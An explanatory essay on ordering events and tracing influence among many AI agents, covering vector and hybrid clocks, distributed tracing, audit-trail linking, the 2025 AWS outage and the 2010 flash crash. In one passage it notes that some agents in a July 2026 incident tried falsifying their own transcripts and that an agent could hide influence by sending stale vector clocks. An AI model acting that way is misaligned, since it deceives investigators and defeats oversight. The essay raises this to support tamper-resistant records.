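A vector clock has one entry per agent, which is a lot to attach to every message if there are thousands of agents. Charron-Bost (1990), in *Concerning the size of clocks*, proved that shorter vectors can't work in general. For any *n*, *n* processes can exchange messages in a pattern that vectors with fewer than *n* entries can't describe correctly.

Charron-Bost also notes that software can pack the entries into one number by giving each agent a prime, raising it to the power of that agent's entry, and multiplying the results. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, T's order becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5⁴ × 7² = 61,250. R's write becomes 2, which divides 61,250, so the write happened before the order. W's read becomes 6, which doesn't divide 61,250, so the read did not. But the packed numbers soon become enormous, so this saves no space. Schwarz and Mattern said that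 nobody had yet proved how much information a timestamp must contain, although they thought a much smaller one was unlikely.

Ward's *On the Scalability of Monitoring and Debugging Distributed Computations* describes an odd worst case, in which every process sends a message to all the others except one neighbour. If every process sends a message to all the others, two numbers per event are enough. Ward estimated that typical runs of real programs with as many as 300 processes needed fewer than ten.

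These shorter timestamps record an event's position in several complete sequences instead of counting events by agent. The purchasing incident needs two sequences, one with W's read as early as possible and one with it as late as possible. R's write comes first in both. W's read is second in the first sequence and eighth in the second, while T's order is eighth in the first and seventh in the second. The read comes before the order in only one sequence, so the two events are concurrent. Somebody has to know the whole run before constructing the sequences, which rules the method out for live monitoring but is much less of a problem for an investigation. Another limitation is that Ward's programs predate AI agents, whose messages may follow different patterns.

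Ward estimated that full vectors would take about 1,000 bytes per event with a few hundred processes and 100,000 bytes with tens of thousands, which he considered infeasible. The July 2026 incident, with 1,200 agents, falls between the two. At four bytes per entry, each vector would take up 4,800 bytes, and attaching one to each of the 70,000 messages and files would have added roughly 340 megabytes, which is easy to store today.

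Agents that start and stop are harder to accommodate. If a company starts 1,000 short-lived agents an hour, the vector can need 24,000 entries after a day, because an agent's events stay in the causal past of later events after the agent has stopped. Fidge suggested treating the vector as a growing list. An agent adds an entry for another agent only when it first hears from it, directly or through others, and a missing entry counts as zero. The lists stay short if agents work in small, separate groups, but if they all read the same message board, each list soon includes nearly every agent that has posted. Every agent also needs an identifier that no other agent has used. If a restarted agent keeps its old name but counts from 0 again, its new events will look like old ones.

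Another way to save space is to send only the entries that have changed since the last message to the same recipient. Schwarz and Mattern warn that this works only if messages arrive in the order they were sent. An investigator also can no longer compare two messages by their timestamps alone, and first has to restore the missing entries from the recipient's records.

### Combining message order with the time of day

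Counters and vectors don't show when anything happened. An investigator who has only the vectors can't match T's order to the supplier's records or tell whether the incident took a second or a month. Counters and vectors also don't capture any influence that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, somebody submits a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who submits a request on another computer. The system has no record of the call, so its counters may put the friend's request first.

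Lamport offered two remedies. The caller can pass on the number of the first request, so that the friend can ask for a higher one. Alternatively, the computers can use real clocks. A cause always gets an earlier stamp than its effect if any two clocks always differ by less than the shortest time an influence can take to travel between machines, with a small allowance for drift. The clocks in the purchasing incident did not meet this condition, because R's mistake took 30 milliseconds to reach T and their clocks differed by 50.

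A hybrid logical clock stamps each event with a time of day and a counter. The agent sets the time to the latest of its own clock's reading, the time in its previous stamp and the time in any message it has just received. If its own clock is ahead of the other two, the counter restarts at 0. Otherwise, the agent sets the counter to one more than the highest counter already attached to that time. Software sorts the stamps by time first and then by counter.

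R's write gets the stamp (70, 0). When T reads the file, T's clock shows only 50, so T takes the 70 from the file and stamps its read (70, 1). T's request gets (70, 2), M's receipt (95, 0) and M's approval (110, 0). T's clock shows 95 when the approval arrives, so the arrival gets (110, 1), and the order gets (130, 0). These stamps correct both mistakes in the original timestamps and still resemble the time of day. They never run ahead of an agent's own clock by more than the largest difference between any two clocks in the group, and they fit into the 64 bits that computers already use for network time.

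Hybrid clocks, like simple counters, can make one of two concurrent events look earlier. W's read gets the stamp (70, 1) and T's request gets (70, 2), although the two are concurrent. One bad clock can also affect other agents. If R's clock were an hour fast, T and M would pick up the error from R's stamp, so systems often reject messages stamped too far ahead of the local clock.

Spanner, Google's worldwide database, instead uses clocks and waits long enough to allow for their error. Its clock service, which relies on GPS receivers and atomic clocks, returns a range that contains the true time. When Spanner saves a change, it picks a timestamp at the late end of the range and hides the change until the early end of a later reading has passed that timestamp. Any change that starts after the first becomes visible must therefore get a later timestamp. This also orders the requests correctly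 in the telephone call example, as long as the caller waits for the first request to finish before calling.

The wait lasts about twice the clock tolerance. If the purchasing company had used this method with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, R's write at 40 would have had the timestamp 120, and nobody could have read version 7 until 140, a wait almost as long as the incident. With a tolerance of 1 millisecond, the wait would be about 2 milliseconds, which would hardly delay an AI agent. But Spanner's timestamps give only an order in time, so they can't show whether one change could have influenced another.

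### Vector clocks for language-model agents

In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) uses vector clocks to control what AI agents do while they run. In his example, one agent tests a change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge the change only if its causal past contains a passing test result, no later test failure, and a security clearance, with the pass and the clearance both applying to the version now up for merging.

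Causal Past Logic is a language for writing such conditions. A condition can refer to another agent's latest event in the deciding agent's causal past, and to what had been true of that other agent up to then. Each agent has a monitor that keeps a vector clock. For every other agent, the monitor also stores which parts of the conditions held at that agent's latest visible event and the values of selected variables, such as the version under test. Messages carry the clock and the stored information. The receiving monitor compares vector clocks and copies the sender's information about an agent only if it is more recent than its own.

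Suppose the tests pass and the committer receives the result. A later test fails, but the committer decides before the message about the failure arrives. The condition holds, and the committer merges the change. A log sorted by sending time would list the failure before the merge, and an investigator might conclude that the committer had ignored it. The vector clocks show that the failure was not in the committer's causal past, so the fault lies in the delay or in the design of the workflow.

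Bollig proved that, after each event, the value the monitor computes for a condition matches the condition's formal definition. The proof assumes that each receiver gets the monitor data its sender attached. The main theorem has been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers a mathematical model of the monitor that leaves out some details of the working software, such as its finite tables.

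The practical tests were small. With four agents and the full merging condition, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate series of tests, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. At that rate, 1,200 agents would add more than 600 kilobytes to every message. The timings exclude encoding, sending and storing the data. Bollig notes that the vectors could omit agents that no condition mentions. That would help a live monitor, but investigators rarely know beforehand which agents will matter.

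He also had an AI coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the right results. One of the harder runs first applied a condition to the wrong agent's history, and the coding agent found the mistake with its own tests. These results suggest that people won't have to write every condition by hand, though six runs on two toy tasks can't show how often such mistakes would survive in a large system.

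*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) uses logical clocks to avoid resending agents documents that haven't changed. A central service gives each document a new version number whenever an agent changes it, and a counter for each agent tracks the order of writes. Version numbers are enough for a single document, but when one document depends on another, the system may need full vector clocks, which it supports but doesn't require by default. If R had copied its 10,000 from a second file, the two files' version numbers would not show that link. Parakhin tested the design only in simulation and measured how much it reduced the text sent to agents, not how well anyone could reconstruct an incident.

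### Possible influence and actual influence

Like the path of messages in the dinner plan, happened-before shows only that influence was possible. Suppose R had checked the weather before writing the wrong figure into the file. The check would be in the causal past of T's order because it came earlier in R's own sequence. The order's vector would be (2,0,4,2), which would not distinguish the harmless check from the harmful write.

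With AI agents, the causal past can become very large. An agent that reads a long message board adds every post on it, and everything that led to those posts, to its causal past, even if it acts on only one of them. The same-agent clause also counts everything the agent did earlier, including steps that are no longer in the text its language model can see. After a few hours on a board with 1,200 agents, nearly every earlier event may be in the causal past of nearly every later one. The vectors would then be correct but would rule out almost no agents as possible causes.

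Excluding an agent is the stronger result, but it depends on complete and accurate records. W's read is outside the order's causal past only if W had no unrecorded route to T, such as a second shared file. An agent could also hide an influence by attaching an old vector to its messages, as if it had never received the most recent messages. Digital signatures would stop it from inventing other agents' events, but not from leaving them out. The software that runs the agents should therefore keep the vectors where the agents can't change them, especially since some of the agents in the July incident tried falsifying their own transcripts.

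## Identifiers that link records, and influence through shared data

To use happened-before, an investigator has to match the receipt of each message to its sending. This is easy in the purchasing incident because T sends M only one request. If T had sent forty in the same second, M's log would contain forty arrivals, and the investigator would have to work out which request each one was. The usual solution is a linking identifier, a code that travels with a message and that both the sender and the receiver write into their logs. Investigators can use these codes to put related events in order without comparing clocks. But agents also influence one another through files, databases and prices, which often carry no such code.

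### How the US order database links records

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of orders in shares and options, handled 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the exchanges' notice in the Federal Register (2025). An order can pass through several brokers before it reaches an exchange, and each broker numbers orders separately. CAT links their records using what its plan calls a "daisy chain approach".

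Suppose a small broker takes a customer's order and numbers it A1. It passes the order to a larger broker, and both record the same code for the transfer. The larger broker numbers the order B7 and sends it to an exchange, which numbers it X3, and both again record a shared code for the transfer. The database can then match A1 to B7 and B7 to X3, and it attaches a single code, the CAT-Order-ID, to every record in the chain.

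The chain also puts the order's events in sequence, so clock tolerances matter only for events that no chain connects.

Brokers also merge and split orders. The legal definition, which the SEC repeats in its order of 27 March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), requires the identifiers to link all reportable events for an order and all orders that result from combining or dividing it. If a broker combines three customers' orders into one, the records for each original order link to the combined order, and a regulator can trace the resulting trade back to all three customers.

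A missing or mistyped code breaks a chain, so the database needs time to collect corrections before it can finish the links. The original plan required provisional links by noon on the day after the trade and final ones by 8 a.m. on the fifth day. The SEC moved the provisional deadline to 9 p.m. in 2023, and in September 2025 it let CAT stop making daily provisional links, a change that the March 2026 order wrote into the plan. CAT now makes provisional links only when a regulator asks, and the final links come on the sixth day instead of the fifth.

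A regulator who asks before 4 a.m. on the second day after the trade should have provisional links by 9 p.m. that day. Later requests should take no more than 14 hours. The exchanges had wanted to accept requests only from senior officers in three SEC divisions, but the SEC removed that limit and gave the exchanges' own regulatory staff the same right. The SEC acknowledged that reviewing a major market event would be slightly slower than before. Until the links are ready, investigators can use the unlinked records but must match them themselves.

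CAT's method of linking records hasn't changed, but it no longer covers all of them. Since December 2024, CAT has not had to link the listed-options quotes of market makers, which are firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The exchanges' December 2025 proposal, which the SEC approved with modifications, also included no longer reprocessing records that arrive late. Without reprocessing, a late record could stay outside its chain. The exchanges never asked the SEC to approve another idea, cutting the time for linking from four days to two, because brokers told them it would add to brokers' costs.

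### Trace and parent identifiers

Software engineers faced the same problem when a single click on a web page began to set off calls to dozens of separate services. They solved it with distributed tracing. The first service gives the request a trace identifier. Each piece of work done for that request, called a span, gets its own identifier and records the identifier of its parent, the span that called it. An investigator can use the parent identifiers to draw the request as a tree.

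The tree only works if every service passes the codes on in the same form. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defined that form in its Trace Context standard. A line of text travels with each web request and has four parts: a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, the calling span's identifier of 16 digits, and a set of flags. One flag indicates whether the caller may have recorded the trace. Many companies record only a sample of their traces to save money, so the trace of an incident may not have been recorded.

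OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies the software that many companies use to create spans and send them to a database. Besides its identifiers, a span has a name, start and end times, and any details the programmer adds. The project's conventions for AI agents standardise those details by giving common names to operations, such as calling a model, invoking an agent or running a tool, and to fields, such as the agent's identifier and the conversation it was part of. Under the conventions as they stood in 2025, software should leave out the text of prompts and replies by default, since it can be long and private. With that default, a trace of the purchasing incident would show that T called a tool to place an order but might not contain the figure 10,000.

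In that trace, T's whole purchase would be one span, with spans beneath it for reading the file, asking M and placing the order. M's approval would sit beneath T's request to M. The only order a parent link establishes is that the parent began before the child. It doesn't show whether the parent waited for the child to finish, or which of two children of the same parent came first. If those children ran on different machines, the investigator can order them only by their timestamps, within the limits of clock tolerance.

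An inaccurate clock can make a child appear to start before its parent. Some trace viewers, such as Jaeger, can shift the child's times to make the order look sensible. This helps an engineer find a slow service, but an investigator should go back to the original timestamps.

R's mistake may not be in T's trace. If R's research began with a different request, it has a different trace identifier, and T's trace shows only that T read a file. If one coordinating program started both agents, R and T appear side by side under the coordinator in the trace tree, which shows that they had the same caller but not that anything passed from R to T.

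### When an agent acts on dozens of messages at once

A span has at most one parent. That suits ordinary web services, where one program calls another and waits for the answer, but suits AI agents much less well. For example, an agent might wake every minute, read the forty newest posts on a message board and decide what to do. The parent of that decision is the timer that woke the agent. The posts are part of the agent's input, but none of them appears in the tree of spans.

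An OpenTelemetry span can also carry links to other spans, including spans in different traces, so the agent's decision could have one link for each of the forty posts. The message board would have to store the trace and span identifiers of every post, and the agent's software would have to copy a post's identifiers whenever the agent read it. By default, the standard software keeps at most 128 links per span. An agent that caught up on an hour of posts from a board as busy as the one in July 2026 could easily exceed that limit.

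If a trace links a decision to forty posts, any of the forty could have changed it, because a language model processes its whole input together and the trace doesn't mark which post mattered. The links still leave fewer candidates than the causal past, which would also include everything the agent had read on previous days. If the software records the exact input for each call to the model, an investigator can rule out direct influence from text that was no longer in that input, although an earlier summary or note may have preserved some of it.

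*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) also points out that a trace may contain every call and still not show which actions an agent took under a particular delegation. If M had allowed T to restock one warehouse while T was also doing routine work for two others, the tree would group T's calls by the program that made them, even though M's permission might cover only some of them. Sharma and Shah propose sending a delegation identifier and a record of the original goal along with the trace codes. They also want operators to be able to find out which stored information influenced a decision and how fresh it was. The paper proposes an architecture but does not test whether it would help investigators reconstruct incidents better.

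### Influence outside the records

A hidden channel is a route of influence that the records miss, such as a phone call through which one computer request, A, leads to another, B. Lamport explains the difficulty by comparing two sets of events. The smaller set contains only events inside the computer system, and the larger also includes relevant outside events, such as the call. A happened before B in the larger set, but the two are concurrent in the smaller one, so no method that uses only the smaller set can guarantee that it will put A first.

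"Concurrent" therefore always means that the existing records contain no path between two events, and later records may add one. If an investigator learns of the phone call and adds it, a path appears between A and B. New records never remove a path, because happened-before consists of every pair of events that the recorded links connect, and extra links leave the existing ones in place. An investigator can rely on a path once it appears, as long as the entries are genuine.

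A design document is a poor guide to which channels exist between agents, because it lists only the intended ones. In the July 2026 incident, there were no intended channels between the agents.

### Cheriton and Skeen against Birman

In the early 1990s, computer scientists argued over how much hidden channels matter for software that delivers messages to a group of programs in causal order. Such software holds each message back until every message that happened before it has arrived. Isis, which Ken Birman and colleagues had developed at Cornell University, was a leading example. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, thought this approach had little merit. Skeen had himself proposed the ordering protocol that Isis first used.

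One of their examples is a factory where two copies of a control program share a database. The first copy receives a request to start processing a batch of goods, and the second receives a request to stop. The database records the start and then the stop. Each copy announces its own change to the other computers, but the announcements can arrive in reverse order, and a computer that receives "stop" and then "start" will treat the batch as still being processed. The delivery software can't prevent this because the copies influenced each other through the database, and the messages alone show the two announcements as concurrent.

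The same thing can happen inside one program when two threads, which are parts of the program that run at the same time, share memory. One thread may change a value before the other does but announce its change later. An AI agent that runs several tool calls in parallel and lets them all write to the same notes has this structure.

In another example, the hidden channel is a fire, which connects two programs that exchange no messages with each other. A program that controls a furnace detects a fire and sends a warning. A separate monitor detects that the fire is out and sends "fire out". The furnace program then detects a second fire and sends another warning. If "fire out" arrives last, the receiver treats the danger as over while the furnace is burning.

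Cheriton and Skeen judged that many interactions between programs, and perhaps most, go through shared resources or the outside world, where causal ordering of messages can miss them. They also objected that causal ordering can link unrelated messages. For example, a program may receive one message and then send another only because a timer went off. The software treats the first message as a possible cause of the second, and may delay the second unnecessarily. Cheriton and Skeen called this false causality, and admitted that nobody had measured how much delay it caused. It also gives an investigator more possible causes to check.

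Cheriton and Skeen also objected that causal ordering can't do some of what a running system needs. It handles messages one at a time, so it can't make a group of changes take effect together, as a bank transfer requires. It is also too weak to enforce most rules about shared data. They argued that it can't even guarantee causal memory, a fairly undemanding rule under which no program sees a change without also being able to see the changes that led to it. *When is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024), by a university teacher preparing a course on distributed systems, revisits this limitation three decades later.

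In *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism*, Birman called their discussion "distorted and incomplete" and their treatment of Isis unfair. According to a reading group's summary of his main arguments (MIT CSAIL, 2013), he pointed out that Isis combined causal ordering with virtual synchrony rather than offering it alone. Under virtual synchrony, the members of a group agree on who belongs to it and on which messages arrived before each change of membership. Birman also thought that programmers shouldn't have to work out which events need ordering, because the system could do it for all of them. He rejected the critics' assumptions about overhead as well.

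Birman had the better case on overhead. MIT CSAIL notes that Cheriton and Skeen gave no measurements, and Isis went on to distribute data at the New York Stock Exchange for more than a decade. But Cheriton and Skeen were right about hidden channels. Virtual synchrony doesn't answer that objection, because a group can fully agree about its members and messages and still have no record of an event outside those messages, such as the fire.

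The reading group thought that by 2013 databases had mostly adopted the critics' approach, leaving programmers to handle ordering themselves. This is partly a loss for investigators, because a platform that automatically records every message does so even if the programmer never thought about investigations, while a record of shared data exists only if somebody remembered to add it. Investigators will want both kinds of record because they fill different gaps.

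### Recording which version each agent read

In the purchasing incident, the shared file has so far carried R's logical clock. Suppose instead that it carries no clock and that the agents' logs don't mention its version. R's log then records the write and T's log records the read, but the link between the two events is missing.

| Event | File carries no clock or version | Logs include the version |
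|---|---|---|
| R writes version 7 | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| W reads the file | (0,1,0,0) | (1,1,0,0) |
| T reads the file | (0,0,1,0) | (1,0,1,0) |
| T asks M for permission | (0,0,2,0) | (1,0,2,0) |
| M receives the request | (0,0,2,1) | (1,0,2,1) |
| M approves | (0,0,2,2) | (1,0,2,2) |
| T receives the approval | (0,0,3,2) | (1,0,3,2) |
| T orders 10,000 units | (0,0,4,2) | (1,0,4,2) |

Without the link, T's order has the vector (0,0,4,2) and R's write has (1,0,0,0). Neither vector is less than the other, so the events are concurrent, and R looks as unrelated to T's order as W does. The records now fit 56 sequences instead of seven for the eight events, because R's write and W's read can each fall anywhere in the sequence.

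The timestamps don't help here, since they put T's read 20 milliseconds before R's write. To an investigator, both kinds of evidence would appear to clear R. The natural suspect would then be T, the first agent in the recorded chain, and the accusation would sound plausible because language models sometimes make up figures.

Cheriton and Skeen's remedy for the factory was to give each database record a version number, so that recipients could put the announcements in order. They describe these numbers as logical clocks on the database's state. The same remedy works for the purchasing incident. If the file system records that R created version 7, and T's log records that T read version 7, the investigator can treat the file as a message from R to T. The vector for T's order becomes (1,0,4,2), which puts R's write back in the order's causal past. As before, the investigator can compute these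 vectors from the logs afterwards.

The log must record which version the agent received. A note that T "read the purchasing file at 50" is not enough if the file changed several times that afternoon. A digital fingerprint of the contents is better, but two agents may write the same contents. If W had also written 10,000, as version 8, the two versions would have identical fingerprints, and only the version number would show whose write T had read.

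Suppose R had noticed its mistake and saved the correct figure, 1,000, as version 8 at 140, ten milliseconds before the order. T's log would show that T was still working from version 7. The investigator would know that the correction existed before the order but never reached T, and could ask why T didn't check the file again. The version number alone wouldn't prove that T read the file before R corrected it, because many systems keep temporary copies of files, and T could have received an old copy after the correction.

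Searches are harder to record than reads of single files. If an agent searches a database for approved suppliers and finds none, it may act on the absence of a record that another agent deleted a moment earlier. The searching agent has read no version of that record, so the log would need a version number for the whole database, or at least for the list of suppliers, at the time of the search.

Prices can have version numbers too. Exchanges number the messages in their data feeds, so a trading program could log each decision with the number of the last price update it used. The CAT-Order-ID links the records of an order to each other, but not to the price that prompted the firm to place it.

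Events outside the computers, such as a fire, have no version numbers, so investigators have to rely on sensors and timestamps. These may be adequate. Timestamps from clocks that are 50 milliseconds off are accurate enough to order two fires ten minutes apart. Cheriton and Skeen accept ordinary timestamps for cases like this, and observe that outside channels are usually much slower than computer networks. A high-speed market is an exception, because a price can pass between programs about as fast as any message.

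### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows that an accident can happen even when version numbers exist. The programs involved were ordinary automation, not AI agents, and they interfered with each other through data that both could change. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most services in Northern Virginia, AWS's most popular region. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many of the others depend on.

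Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates internet names into machine addresses. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes how AWS kept those addresses up to date. A program called the planner monitored the machines that distribute traffic and wrote plans for how much each should receive. Three other programs, called enactors, carried out the plans. They ran in separate groups of data centres so that the failure of one would not stop the updates.

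In AWS's account, two of the enactors got out of step:

1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It was, but the enactor then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The planner went on writing newer plans, and the second enactor applied one of them.
3. The first enactor finally wrote its plan, which was now old, over the newer one. It did not repeat its check.
4. The second enactor started a routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the first enactor had just put into force.

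DynamoDB's name now resolved to no addresses, and the automation could not repair this, so engineers had to intervene. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB's errors lasted from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October until 2:40 a.m. on 20 October. Other services were affected until 2:20 that afternoon, more than fourteen hours after the errors began.

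The explanation depends on which plan was older and what each enactor had last checked. Accurate timestamps would have shown that the old plan replaced the new one, but not that the first enactor was relying on an outdated check. A log of messages between the enactors would not have shown that either, because they affected each other through the DNS records.

The case shows that an agent's log should record the version each write replaced, as well as its reads. The first enactor's log would then show that it checked its plan against one version and wrote it over another. Many databases can also refuse a write if the data has changed since the writer last read it. That would have stopped the first enactor at the third step and left a record of the refusal, which is useful evidence.

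### Common causes

Two agents may make the same mistake without either having influenced the other. They may run on the same language model, follow the same badly worded prompt or read the same wrong document. Suppose the instructions for R and W both give last year's total instead of this month's need. Both agents will arrive at 10,000, even if they never share a file.

The main message board in the July 2026 incident is probably an example. An agent set it up without knowing about the earlier board. The agents behind the two boards were of the same kind, worked in the same software and faced the same obstacle, which is enough to explain why they had the same idea.

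A large number of matching mistakes doesn't prove that agents influenced each other. For example, two agents might do the same thousand tasks without ever seeing each other's work. Their shared instruction is misleading in 10% of the tasks. Each agent gets the answer wrong 80% of the time when the instruction is misleading and 1% of the time otherwise, so each is wrong in 8.9% of all tasks. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about eight of the thousand tasks. Because they share the misleading instruction, both are wrong in about 64.

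The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described a way to test for this in the 1950s. If a common cause *C* fully explains why *A* and *B* tend to occur together, the connection should disappear when *C* is held fixed:

P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

The same must hold when *C* is absent. In the example, an investigator would look only at the tasks with the misleading instruction. The second agent is wrong in 80% of them whether or not the first one is, so they show no sign of influence. If the second agent had been wrong in 95% of the tasks where the first was wrong, and in 20% of the others, the instruction could not be the whole explanation. The agents might be influencing each other, or they might share a second cause, such as a tendency of the model they both run on.

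This test needs many comparable tasks, so it cannot be applied to a single incident. There, the investigator has to look at the routes by which influence could have reached each agent. If the logs treat the delivery of a shared prompt as a message, the prompt will be in the causal past of both agents, and neither agent will be in the other's. But a model's habits come from training that long predates the logs, so no logged path will lead back to their source. Logs can at least record which model and prompt version each agent used. If two agents shared both, the investigator should be slow to infer contact from their similar behavior.

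Separating the agents would protect W if R had misled it through the file, but would achieve nothing if a bad instruction had misled both. In that case, a backup like W would also offer much less protection than the company thinks, because it tends to fail on the same tasks as the agent it backs up.

Two agents can respond to the same event and also to each other, and these influences are especially hard to separate in markets. Two trading programs that sell within the same second may be reacting to the same news, or one may be reacting to a price that the other has just pushed down. In either case, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows two orders with separate identifiers.

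## The 2010 flash crash: what the records settled and what stayed disputed

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Thousands of traders and trading programs were reacting to the same prices and to one another. Investigators had much better records of this "flash crash" than they are likely to have of most incidents involving AI agents, yet economists still disagree about its cause.

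Most of the disagreement concerns two products that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY is a fund with shares that trade on many exchanges, including Nasdaq, whose computers are in New Jersey. Arbitrage traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other, which normally keeps the two prices in line.

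Prices had been falling all day on news of Europe's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on its shares. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. At about 2:42 the E-mini began to plunge. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) reports that the orders waiting to buy it had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40, and to about 1,000 roughly four minutes later.

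At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price recovered soon afterwards. Many individual shares collapsed only after the pause. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). By about 3:00 most prices were close to their levels before the plunge.

### Collecting the records

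The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, investigated the crash with the SEC. Twelve days after the crash, the agencies published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The staff wrote that reconstructing even a few hours of trading meant working through millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. The methods that firms and exchanges used to create and collect their data were "neither standardized nor fully automated".

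Berman, who worked on the inquiry at the SEC, said the CFTC assembled the E-mini data within a few weeks because a single exchange runs that market. For shares, every exchange had its own formats and conventions, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data in one database. Even matching a trade with the price on offer at the time was hard. Ideally, the SEC would have had a record of every order on every venue, including who sent it and what happened to it, but none existed. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail later that May. Berman said that with that system in place, he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

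People in the industry warned the team that nobody could reconstruct trading down to the millisecond, because the data contained too many lags and uncertainties. The team mostly grouped its data by the minute instead. This was precise enough to show that a shortage of buyers in the share market had not dragged the E-mini down, because the shortage in the E-mini came first. The gap between the two was wide enough that clock errors of a second or two would not have changed their order.

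The staff also asked traders, brokers and exchanges why they had acted as they did. Teams of 20 or more from across the SEC held up to four long interviews a day at the peak. Most firms said that prices were moving too fast and that they were hitting their own limits on risk and losses. The staff had expected to hear about the exchanges' conflicting rules for slowing down trading. Many firms could not tell whether the prices were real or the product of a data fault, and in either case they preferred to stop trading. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next, and Berman marvelled that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for them when they were down 23%.

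An exchange's log can show that a firm withdrew its orders, but not that it did so because it distrusted its data. The firms explained their reasons in interviews, but like other testimony, their accounts may be unreliable. They gave them weeks later, when many people were looking for someone to blame.

### What the E-mini trading records established

The fullest study of the traders' behaviour, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, also began at the CFTC. It examined every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May. The agencies' final report used an early version of the analysis, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

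CME's records gave the time of each trade only to the second. On the three days before the crash, roughly 20 trades took place every second, and on 6 May the number of trades more than doubled. Timestamps alone would therefore have left dozens of trades tied. But each record also had a sequence number that put the trades within a second in order. One computer system matched all the trades, so it could number them without comparing clocks. The records also contained:

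- an identifier for the buyer's account and one for the seller's
- an identifier for the order, which linked all the trades that one order had produced
- a flag for the side that triggered the trade, as opposed to the side whose order was already waiting

With the account identifiers, Kirilenko and colleagues could sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The researchers called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They classified accounts using only the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash would not define the groups.

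The High Frequency Traders' combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts long or short, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the halt, traders who were reducing their position for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than traders who were increasing theirs bought. The usual middlemen were never going to absorb that difference, and most of it went to a third group, whose members were probably buying E-minis and selling shares at the same time. That would have carried the selling from Chicago into the share market.

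The High Frequency Traders bought during the early part of the fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, while the price was dropping further. Their selling could have pushed the price down, been prompted by the falling price, or both. Because holdings and price affect each other, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how they moved together, second by second, "without making causal inferences". They found that the relationship between the High Frequency Traders' holdings and the price was much the same during the fall as on the previous three days, while the relationship for the Market Makers changed.

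That finding is evidence against the idea that the fastest programs suddenly began to behave differently. It doesn't rule out that they contributed to the crash, because a program can follow the same rule every day and do harm only when the market is short of buyers.

The sequence numbers allowed a test that whole-second timestamps could not. Each time the lowest asking price rose, Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the last 100 contracts sold at the old price. On the days before the crash, High Frequency Traders had triggered 57.7% of that buying, compared with 34% of such buying overall. Just after the price rose, their share was under 15%. They were evidently buying the last contracts at the old price just before it rose, and the pattern on 6 May was similar.

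But the trade records left out every order that did not lead to a trade, so Kirilenko and colleagues could not tell whether the fast traders were responding to other people's changing orders or acting on information of their own. The trader who later became the best-known suspect had placed thousands of orders and cancelled them all. Such a trader would not have appeared in the data, although every other trader could have seen the orders.

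Their manuscript also contains a small time-zone error that could mislead anyone building a timeline. When quoting the official report, it gives the start of the large sale as 2:32 Central time, an hour too late, although its own calculations correctly use 1:32 Central. Chicago's records are in Central time, and most accounts of the crash are in Eastern.

### The dispute over the large seller

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final report came out on 30 September. It gave the 75,000-contract sale a leading role. The preliminary report had been more cautious. Investigators had already found the sale, but about half of the contracts had been sold after 2:45, while the price was recovering. Berman said it would have been premature to blame the seller on that basis.

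The staff changed their minds because of what other traders did. In Berman's account, the effect of the sale took several minutes to spread, as other programs bought the contracts and then tried to resell them. The seller's program may have made this worse because it sold in proportion to the market's volume. When fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises even if nobody new wants to buy, so the program sells faster. Such a loop can do damage even if no individual sale coincides with a drop in the price.

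FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* printed Waddell & Reed's reply that its trading made up about 1% of the day's volume, that it was one of around 250 firms trading at the time, and that the market normally absorbed orders of that size easily. The 1% figure is correct, since about 5.7 million contracts traded that day, but it isn't very relevant. The program was selling around 9% of the volume while it ran, and its 75,000 contracts were more than ten times what the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together were willing to hold.

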